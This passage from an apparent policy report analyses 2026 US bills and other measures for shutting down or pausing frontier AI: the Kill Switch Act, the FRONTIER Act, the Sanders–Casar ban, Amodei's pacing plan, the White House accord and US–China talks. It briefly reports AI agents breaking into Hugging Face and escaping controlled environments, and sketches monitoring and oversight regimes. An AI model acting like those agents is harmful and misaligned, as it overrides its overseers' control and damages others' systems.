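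Moran was Lieu's only cosponsor when they introduced the Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act began with three Republicans and three Democrats, according to BillTrack50. By 18 November it had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

None of the four main sponsors presented a bill as a way to hold AI back. Lieu argued that AI was moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needed clear authority to shut down a rogue model instead of "awkwardly" using an export law. Moran said, "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should." Rep. Jay Obernolte's office promised protection from catastrophic risk, "clear rules of the road" for developers, and continued American leadership.

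Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, went further in Lieu's press release, saying "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" and predicting that companies able to shut down their AI agents would release products sooner and win more customers. Connor Leahy, whose group ControlAI campaigns for a superintelligence ban, endorsed the same bill as a step towards dealing with the risk of human extinction. The July letter had drawn a similar mix of people who wanted AI to speed up safely and people who wanted it to stop.

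But every supporter in the press release was an advocacy group, and none of them would have to build a kill switch, so their support is weaker evidence than Anthropic's qualified approval of SB 1047 in 2024.

Business opinion on the FRONTIER Act is less clear. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest federal proposal so far but predicted that it might not entirely please either safety advocates or big technology companies. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said large AI developers and safety advocates already both supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits, but he did not list emergency orders.

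In November, a roadmap from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for emergency government power to halt the deployment of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk, according to Lau and colleagues. This power would keep a dangerous model away from customers without stopping anyone from training it.

### The fight over state laws

Most of the public argument about the FRONTIER Act has been about a different clause, which would override some state AI laws. The Kill Switch Act has no such clause.

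The dispute began on 4 June, when Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. For three years, or longer if Congress extended the ban, it would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models. Carson, who later praised the Kill Switch Act, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. ARI ran advertisements against the idea in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, according to Roll Call (2026).

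Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, described the draft as a bipartisan compromise disliked on all sides. It advised against passing it as written, but thought a version with narrower limits on the states and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

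The FRONTIER Act itself is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the Act's targets. Those duties don't include shutdown, so a state could apparently still pass a shutdown requirement like SB 1047's.

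The narrower clause has no end date, though, and states would lose their powers as soon as the bill became law, while the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write its main rules and developers would have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks. In a statement republished by Capitol Releases, AVERI, a research institute that works on auditing AI, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but said state laws should stay in force until their replacements were ready.

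Technology companies want one national set of AI rules. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The industry has struggled to persuade Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

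*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a 1 December panel with speakers from three of the opposing camps. Matt Schruers of the CCIA asked for a consistent national approach. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, complained that "three years is a lifetime in AI", although that time limit was in the June draft. But Fiefia also said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is the purpose of the emergency orders. He objected to what the states would have to give up in return.

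On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let state laws stricter than the federal one stand. It would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. By the start of December, she had not released the full text and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without him.

Her change should please Lieu, who accepts that federal rules can replace state ones but opposes a federal ceiling. It could also reduce support for the bill among Republicans and the industry, since a single national standard was the benefit they were most likely to get from it. A dispute over who regulates audits could therefore defeat a new power to suspend frontier development.

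### Sponsors without a vote

In September, Obernolte told a broadband conference that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote in December on a package that might include it. The bill had gone to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The Science Committee had already approved 11 related bills, but none had reached the House floor. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, said that month that Congress could not rush AI legislation, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports.

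The Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu wants to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress in January. He called it "a common sense idea" that Congress could finish by then. On 18 November, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, without opposition. Moran now co-chairs a new AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members from both parties.

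Lieu's promotion will help him more from January, because Republicans run the House until then. Bills that haven't passed by the end of this Congress will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but in the Senate they will be four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on a bill. They would also need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

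So far, both bills have shown that a few politicians in each party are willing to sponsor legislation that would let the government shut down AI. That matters somewhat because Moran and Obernolte are Republicans, and their party's president has dismissed the industry's warnings. But sponsoring a bill carries little political risk, and its cosponsors may vote against a later version. The Chip Security Act, by comparison, won the support of an entire committee, and SB 1047 won majorities in two chambers.

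The apparent lack of a fight over the emergency powers is also only weak evidence that companies accept them. Most of the votes against SB 1047 in California's Senate came only after a summer of lobbying. Companies have little reason to spend money fighting a federal shutdown power while it sits in committee, especially if a dispute over state laws may stop one of the bills anyway.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, will join the House in January. Crowell & Moring's summary of his AI agenda includes independently verified safety standards, fines and whistleblower protections, but no shutdown requirement.

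## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, six weeks after Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would stop frontier AI development in the United States immediately. He introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Sanders is an independent socialist from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would impose the pause that advocates of halt preparedness leave out of their proposals, so its reception should help show what they gain by leaving it out. The comparison is imperfect because Sanders and Casar also asked for several other drastic measures.

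### A ban, a pause and a new department

The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose this. The bill would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules.

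The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, included any AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. In their press release of 23 September, available as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the AI has to exceed human abilities across most domains. Both versions also include AI that could disempower humanity. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a person. Under the first wording, prosecutors could have quoted him as evidence that OpenAI was selling a banned product.

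The ban would also cover AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The ban could affect existing models, including the one that led Anthropic to tighten its biological-weapons safeguards in 2025. Which models it covered would depend largely on how the department measured these abilities, and the companies have found them difficult to measure.

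During the pause, companies could keep selling the covered models they had already released, but they couldn't fine-tune them. Unless Congress made an exception for repairs, a developer couldn't retrain a model to close a security hole or to remove the dangerous abilities that the new department is supposed to get rid of.

The pause has no end date, and the president, who would appoint the department's leaders, would have a lot of control over how long it lasted. A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by hiring quickly and approving weak rules, while one who liked it could prolong it by leaving a few posts empty. Even after the pause, developers would have to submit plans to the department before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one.

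The Standard reports that people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

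The bill would also instruct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence and use export controls to stop it from being built abroad. But the American pause would start whether or not other countries joined. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, had objected to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement.

This bill could stop much more than the two standby bills. It would end new frontier training across the United States, though companies could still train models below the limit. Chinese companies could continue frontier training and might catch up within months. The bill would stop development first and leave the government to build most of the machinery for a halt afterwards, which is the reverse of the order that advocates of preparation recommend.

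Sanders presented the pause partly as a way to enforce the companies' own promises. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Meta's promise to "stop development", a similar one from OpenAI, and Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. His staff claim that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up these promises. This is an exaggeration, since OpenAI had just kept its largest planned run on hold and Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training. But Anthropic had also withdrawn the general pledge they quoted, which strengthens their case for a law.

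### The data-centre moratorium

Sanders had proposed a different pause in March. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed a long list of protections. Under those protections, federal officials would have to approve AI products before release, workers would share in the profits, and communities could veto new sites. Even after Congress passed them, the moratorium would continue until Congress expressly ended it. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

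Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called their data centre moratorium bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). That description is generous, because companies could continue training in the data centres they already had. The bill would limit the industry's growth for years, but it would not stop any training runs on the day it became law.

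One part of the bill would help prepare for a halt. The secretary of energy would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, including its energy use, noise and wastewater, and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. The reports would not cover the number of chips, so they would fall short of the register MIRI wants. Still, officials planning a national halt would find a list of the large sites useful.

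Sanders introduced the Senate bill without cosponsors. The House version, H.R. 9442, followed on 24 June and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Foreign Affairs Committee, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The Texas Association of Business complained in *Fear is not a policy framework* (2026) that the moratorium "hands the future to China". A Townhall commentary (2026) accused Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez of "playing politics with America's economic future" and of threatening jobs.

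### Support from the laboratories and the right

Some current employees of AI companies endorsed the superintelligence ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and said people "shouldn't be playing such games" with it. Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who stressed that he was not speaking for his employer, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Their endorsements show that some employees of frontier companies will publicly support a ban. The article names no company that endorsed the bill, although OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the July letter.

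Some conservatives share the sponsors' aim. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, as CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* reports. But the statement allowed for the prohibition to be lifted eventually, whereas the bill's is permanent.

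On 15 September 2026, Bannon spoke right after Sanders at the institute's conference in Washington. He wanted to cut off exchanges of chips, technology and knowledge with China and to send home Chinese nationals working in American laboratories. "We're not doomers," he told the audience. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) found little sign that the two men agreed on how to regulate the technology. Bannon's proposals would also make it harder to reach the agreement Sanders wants with China.

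Agreement about the danger does not help a politician much if the two sides want opposite remedies. The same gap appears in *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a column The Blaze published before the bill existed. The columnist, a conservative who had helped Beck write a book, shared almost all of Sanders's fears but was reluctant to call for new regulation, because he thought sweeping government interventions usually create more problems than they solve.

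### The case against it

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the bill as soon as Sanders announced it. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, argues in *Sanders Casar AI ban would sacrifice American innovation competitiveness* (2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. He considers the worst risks still speculative, so he thinks safety research should continue alongside development. He also argues that China would not stop just because the United States did.

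The summer's break-ins weaken the second argument, at least for hacking, although they don't show that superintelligence would kill anyone. The argument about China is harder to answer because it holds even if the danger is real. If only the United States paused, Chinese companies could still build the same dangerous systems. Sanders proposed a treaty, pointing out that Ronald Reagan had negotiated one with Mikhail Gorbachev. But Reagan didn't give up American missiles before Gorbachev agreed to give up Soviet ones. The best reply is Barnett and Scher's suggestion that rivals may trust a country more if it stops first, but nobody has tested it on AI.

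Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, also cited China. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he told CNN. He said he supported guardrails but that companies, rather than Congress, should police safety.

### Three bills in one Congress

The table sets the ban beside the two standby bills. All three were still in committee when last reported.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
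|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | One Democrat and one Republican at introduction | Three Democrats and three Republicans at introduction | Democrats in the House, the independent Sanders in the Senate |
| Committee action | Sent to House Homeland Security | Sent to House Energy and Commerce, and Science | Sent to House Oversight and Senate Commerce |
| Organised opposition | Little visible | Mostly to the clause overriding state laws | ITIF opposed the ban itself |
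| What it could stop | A deployed system after an incident | A named company's model, including one in development | New frontier training throughout the United States |

The standby bills have not clearly advanced further than the ban, but they differ from it in their sponsors and the objections they drew. Both standby bills attracted Republicans. The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act concerns state laws rather than its emergency orders, whereas ITIF objected to the ban's central purpose.

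The prison terms probably don't explain much of this. The FRONTIER Act, which Republicans sponsored, would also send wilful violators to prison for up to ten years. Senators from both parties backed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegiSletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). That bill's last listed action was being referred to a committee the day it was introduced, so bipartisan sponsorship doesn't guarantee progress either. Dissolving a company is a harsher penalty than any of these, but Castro didn't mention the penalties.

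Removing the permanent ban on superintelligence and the prison terms from the September bill would probably not have won over its opponents. The data-centre moratorium had neither, but Sanders still introduced it alone in the Senate, and the Texas business group still said it would help China. The comparison is rough because the moratorium had its own unpopular additions, such as requirements for union jobs, and it threatened construction companies and landowners who have no stake in frontier training.

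That leaves the pause and the sponsors' politics, which are hard to separate. Johnson objected to a moratorium as such, and Castro's argument about China would apply to any American pause, whoever proposed it. But Sanders and Casar wrote about "oligarchs" and "Big Tech CEOs", language that a Republican who agreed with them about superintelligence might not want to endorse. Townhall's attack on the data-centre bill was as much about Sanders's politics as about data centres. A Republican and a moderate Democrat could settle which matters more by introducing a bill for a short pause with no permanent ban, but nobody has done that.

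The pause is probably a larger obstacle than the sponsors' politics to winning over companies and the Republican leadership, because it would hurt them the most no matter who sponsored it. The sponsors' politics may matter more to individual Republicans who fear superintelligence and might otherwise have signed.

### Can an extreme demand help a moderate one?

Even if the ban never passes, it could make the milder bills more or less likely to pass. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. An extreme demand may make a moderate one look reasonable, or it may discredit everybody who seems to belong to the same movement. Herbert Haines helped establish the idea in the 1980s with research that found donations to moderate American civil rights groups rose as more radical groups became prominent.

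In online experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in the animal-rights and climate movements. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used extreme tactics, such as destroying property. Extreme aims didn't have this effect. Many would call Sanders's aim extreme, but introducing a bill is a conventional tactic. These experiments therefore give little reason to expect his bill to help the moderates. They also measured the opinions of ordinary people, who, unlike legislators, don't answer to party leaders or donors.

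The clearest attempt to benefit from the contrast came from Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", then asked for "a more measured approach". Fist and Khan had similarly used the proposed data-centre ban as an example of the clumsy laws politicians may pass if nobody prepares better ones. There is no sign that the contrast won any of them a vote. Steinhauser had called for a verifiable deal between Trump and Xi the day before Sanders announced the ban, so the ban can't have caused his more moderate position.

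Other developments are consistent with a helpful effect but have simpler explanations. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. They cited AI agents escaping from controlled environments. Several possible presidential candidates also rushed to release AI plans that month, when new warnings were coming from inside the industry almost every week.

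The argument over data centres may be a better example. Months after Sanders demanded a moratorium, the House scheduled a vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, meant to shield households from higher energy costs. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill with similar protections, Crowell & Moring report. Sanders may have made these measures look moderate, but anger over electricity bills could easily have produced both his demand and the milder response. The White House was also promoting a pledge on energy costs by early April, about two weeks after he introduced the moratorium. The Senate bill would also change federal permitting, so it might not slow construction at all.

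There is also slight evidence that demanding a ban did harm. After rejecting a moratorium in his CNN interview, Johnson said that if Congress rushed into an emergency session "to try to regulate AI", the country would lose the race to China. He used much the same argument against a pause and against regulation in general, even though lawmakers had been urging him to pass milder safeguards. If other Republicans also treat the two alike, the proposed ban could hurt the standby bills. But Johnson might have resisted those bills anyway, and Republicans were still sponsoring the FRONTIER Act in November. The evidence doesn't establish an effect in either direction.

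### After the November elections

Sanders and Casar wanted their bill to be a top priority if Democrats won the House and Senate, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. After Democrats won both, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who had helped introduce the House bill, wrote that a pause, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence should be "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1".

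Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, based his own plan on the Sanders–Casar proposal. Crowell & Moring list his plan's measures as a ban on superintelligence, a ban on recursive self-improvement, an independent safety agency and compulsory reporting of breaches, but they don't list a general pause. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning against local data centres, called for a pause on AI development.

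Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who cosponsored the ban, plans a narrower pause. His Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. Employees who released unauthorised systems or disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties. He has also supported part of what a halt would require, calling in September for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

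Unlike a pause on every large model, a prohibition based on self-improvement might let companies keep making ordinary improvements to their products. But officials would need a reliable test for self-improvement. In February, Anthropic found it hard to judge its own model against a similar threshold, and a new agency would probably struggle too.

The election gave supporters of a pause more votes in Congress, but these examples don't show that anyone changed their mind. Ansari and Khanna already backed the Sanders–Casar bill, and El-Sayed was following it. Crowell & Moring describe emerging bipartisan support for ideas ranging from kill switches to superintelligence bans, but the politicians they name as supporters of a ban are all Democrats except Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats. Even in the new Senate, supporters would need some Republican votes to end debate. Lieu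 plans to keep pushing the AI Kill Switch Act, so Democrats who want to act on AI will have a milder bill to support.

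## How the White House and Beijing responded to calls for pacing

Donald Trump will be president until January 2029 whatever the new Congress passes, and a verified international halt would also need Xi Jinping's consent. Both governments rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026. Some advocates of halt preparedness think they could still win over such leaders, because a government determined to win the AI race has its own reasons to build the tools a halt would need.

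### Preparation for a president who wants to win

A president who had no interest in slowing AI and only wanted to beat China could still use much of MIRI's off switch. Besides catching smugglers and terrorists, a register of large chip clusters and checks on what they were computing might expose a Chinese company training a model through a front company. Tighter security at the laboratories would make it harder to steal a model's weights. The president could also agree with China to stand ready for a halt without giving up the US lead, because neither country would have to stop unless the other did.

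This argument works best for tools that one country can build alone and use against others. An international halt would also require American officials to let foreign inspectors into American data centres, and a president who wants to win has obvious reasons to refuse. If the argument persuades governments, they would probably accept monitoring at home, chip tracking abroad and perhaps a hotline, but mutual inspections would be much harder to get.

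### Amodei asks for a slower pace

In their July letter, the employees had asked for tools to slow AI but had not asked anyone to use them. Dario Amodei, who had signed the letter, went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The break-in at Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

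His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". They would need the government's help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
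3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. But he wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted a slowdown now, which was more than the July letter asked for but much less than an off switch.

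Amodei (2026) was blunter in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. This is hard to reconcile with his colleagues' claim, in a June essay, that everyone would benefit from having the option of a temporary pause. Amodei did propose that Congress legislate speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei has to believe careful management can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier AI while setting a good example. Mowshowitz considers the example "woefully inadequate".

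### What the other companies agreed to

Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but thought parts of the plan would need another look. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported the evaluators, but wanted companies to spread AI's benefits faster and said a "handful of entities" could not be allowed to control AI.

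Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new abilities from the public. This greatly qualifies his agreement, because holding back releases would do nothing about unreleased models, and one of those was among the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

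Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company can delay a model by itself, but the July signatories had asked for help because they doubted that companies would keep doing so while their rivals didn't.

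The promises about evaluators were therefore much firmer than those about speed. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* similarly observes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

### Trump and Johnson

Trump replied on 14 September, calling the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy" (WLRN reproduces the post). He seems to have found the request suspicious, but executives are usually more believable when they ask for a rule that would hurt their own companies.

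Trump also told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI, according to a TechRadar feature also titled *Pacing the Frontier*. The commentator Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman responded indirectly by saying Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

On 26 September, after hosting Xi in Washington, Trump repeated that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed a lead over China of at least a year and perhaps two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said he would rather not "integrate" with China because of that lead, adding, "I'm not looking to open it up." Trump ruled out a slowdown, but his reluctance to open up is worse news for advocates of preparation, because rivals can't verify a halt without opening up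 to each other.

House Speaker Mike Johnson had already rejected a moratorium because of China. On 13 September he told NBC that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. The House had only one more week in session before the elections, so in practice he was ruling out any new law until after them. Two months later, during the Nvidia spying scandal, he supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill, so he was evidently willing to control AI hardware to keep it from China.

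### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set out a White House position on monitoring. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, the main US electronic-spying agency, would use the tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

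Developers could then choose to let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they shared it with other trusted partners. That part of the order does not authorise any compulsory licence, permit or government clearance for developing or releasing AI models. The order therefore separates examining a model from delaying it, which is roughly the distinction that advocates of preparation want politicians to draw. But it contains no plan for what officials would do if a test alarmed them.

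Even voluntary inspection was controversial. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, a draft executive order would have asked for models up to 90 days before release, but industry representatives argued that this would slow their products. Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but refused a few hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes the final version as scaled back.

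It is unclear how much else changed, since Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the final text was nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May. If that was the draft Trump had refused, the main dispute may have been over the length of a voluntary review. Industry representatives were treating a form of preparation as a slowdown, as critics of halt preparedness would predict.

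Ten days after Trump signed the order, his Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign users from its newest models. The administration was clearly willing to stop a model, but it had avoided writing down in advance when and how it would do so.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company would monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, partly to make sure they didn't hack anything. An internal team and an independent outside evaluator would each check that the monitoring worked, and a committee of the company's board would oversee it all.

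The accord names no common auditor or standard tests. It imposes no new legal requirements, although Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did agree that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Zuckerberg, who saw no need for a general slowdown, called the accord "a significant positive step".

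Companies have promised to fix any serious problem an evaluator finds, but the evaluator's reports go to the company's board, so the government might never see them. The four layers also include no threshold at which training must stop. In that respect the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which companies promised not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't keep below a set threshold. Officials preparing for a halt would get more competent evaluators to call on, but no new way to stop a training run.

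The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. This could confuse the debate over a ban, because if officials call ordinary chatbots "super intelligence", a bill to ban superintelligence will sound like a bill to ban all AI.

### Beijing's reply

China also rejected the slowdown. Asked about Amodei's proposal, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. According to White, Guo said China had no plans to slow down. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, calling pacing an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. TechRadar reports that Beijing accused the Americans of following a "Cold War playbook", whereas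 Alberto attributes the phrase to Xi himself.

Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would put the United States and the world in grave danger, and he wanted to keep American export controls on chips. Chinese officials could easily see this as a plan for the leading country to slow its rival down while continuing to restrict that rival's access to hardware.

Unlike Trump, Chinese officials did not dismiss the danger. That same week, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party, partly because of cyberattacks. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* contrasts Trump's repeated dismissals with Xi's more measured view that AI must develop under human control. But Xi also planned to develop AI faster. At a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies that month, he announced plans for a shared cloud platform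 to help members train models.

### The US–China dialogue

US and Chinese officials had begun discussing AI during trade consultations before Xi arrived in Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, described these exchanges as candid and constructive. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), it promised another exchange by November. Three days after the announcement, Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

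The incident channel could be useful even if neither country ever slows down. In a November article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche raised the problem of how Washington would convince Beijing that it hadn't ordered an attack if agents like OpenAI's broke into Chinese infrastructure. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the agreement defined an "incident" and who would answer at each end. A stolen model would need very different officials from a market crash caused by AI.

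Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had hoped the November talks would include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

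Trump and Xi did not settle their dispute over chips. Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes that remained. During the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he also said "we have to watch it".

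By early December, the dialogue had produced an agreement to set up an incident channel, some exchanges of views and an oral understanding about military decisions. None of the announced terms involves counting chips, inspecting data centres or stopping training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump found it easier to approve talks because he was confident in the American lead.

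### Would a standby agreement favour China?

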